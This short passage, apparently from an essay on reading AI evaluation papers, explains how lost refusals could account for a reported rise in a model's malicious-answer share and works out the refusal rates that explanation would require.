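If a paper leaves out the refusal rate, readers can work out how high it must have been for lost refusals to explain the result. When a model's existing answers stay the same, lost refusals can't raise the malicious share by more than the original refusal rate. They can therefore explain a rise from 4% to 16% only if the model originally refused at least 12% of the questions. If the newly answered questions draw malicious answers as often as the old ones did, the minimum is 75%, because the model has to answer four times as many questions.

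Readers can then ask the original model a sample of the paper's questions, if the model is available. If it answers nearly all of them, newly answered questions can't explain a large rise. If it refuses most of them, the rise is weak evidence of malice unless the paper also shows malicious answers to questions the original model would have answered.
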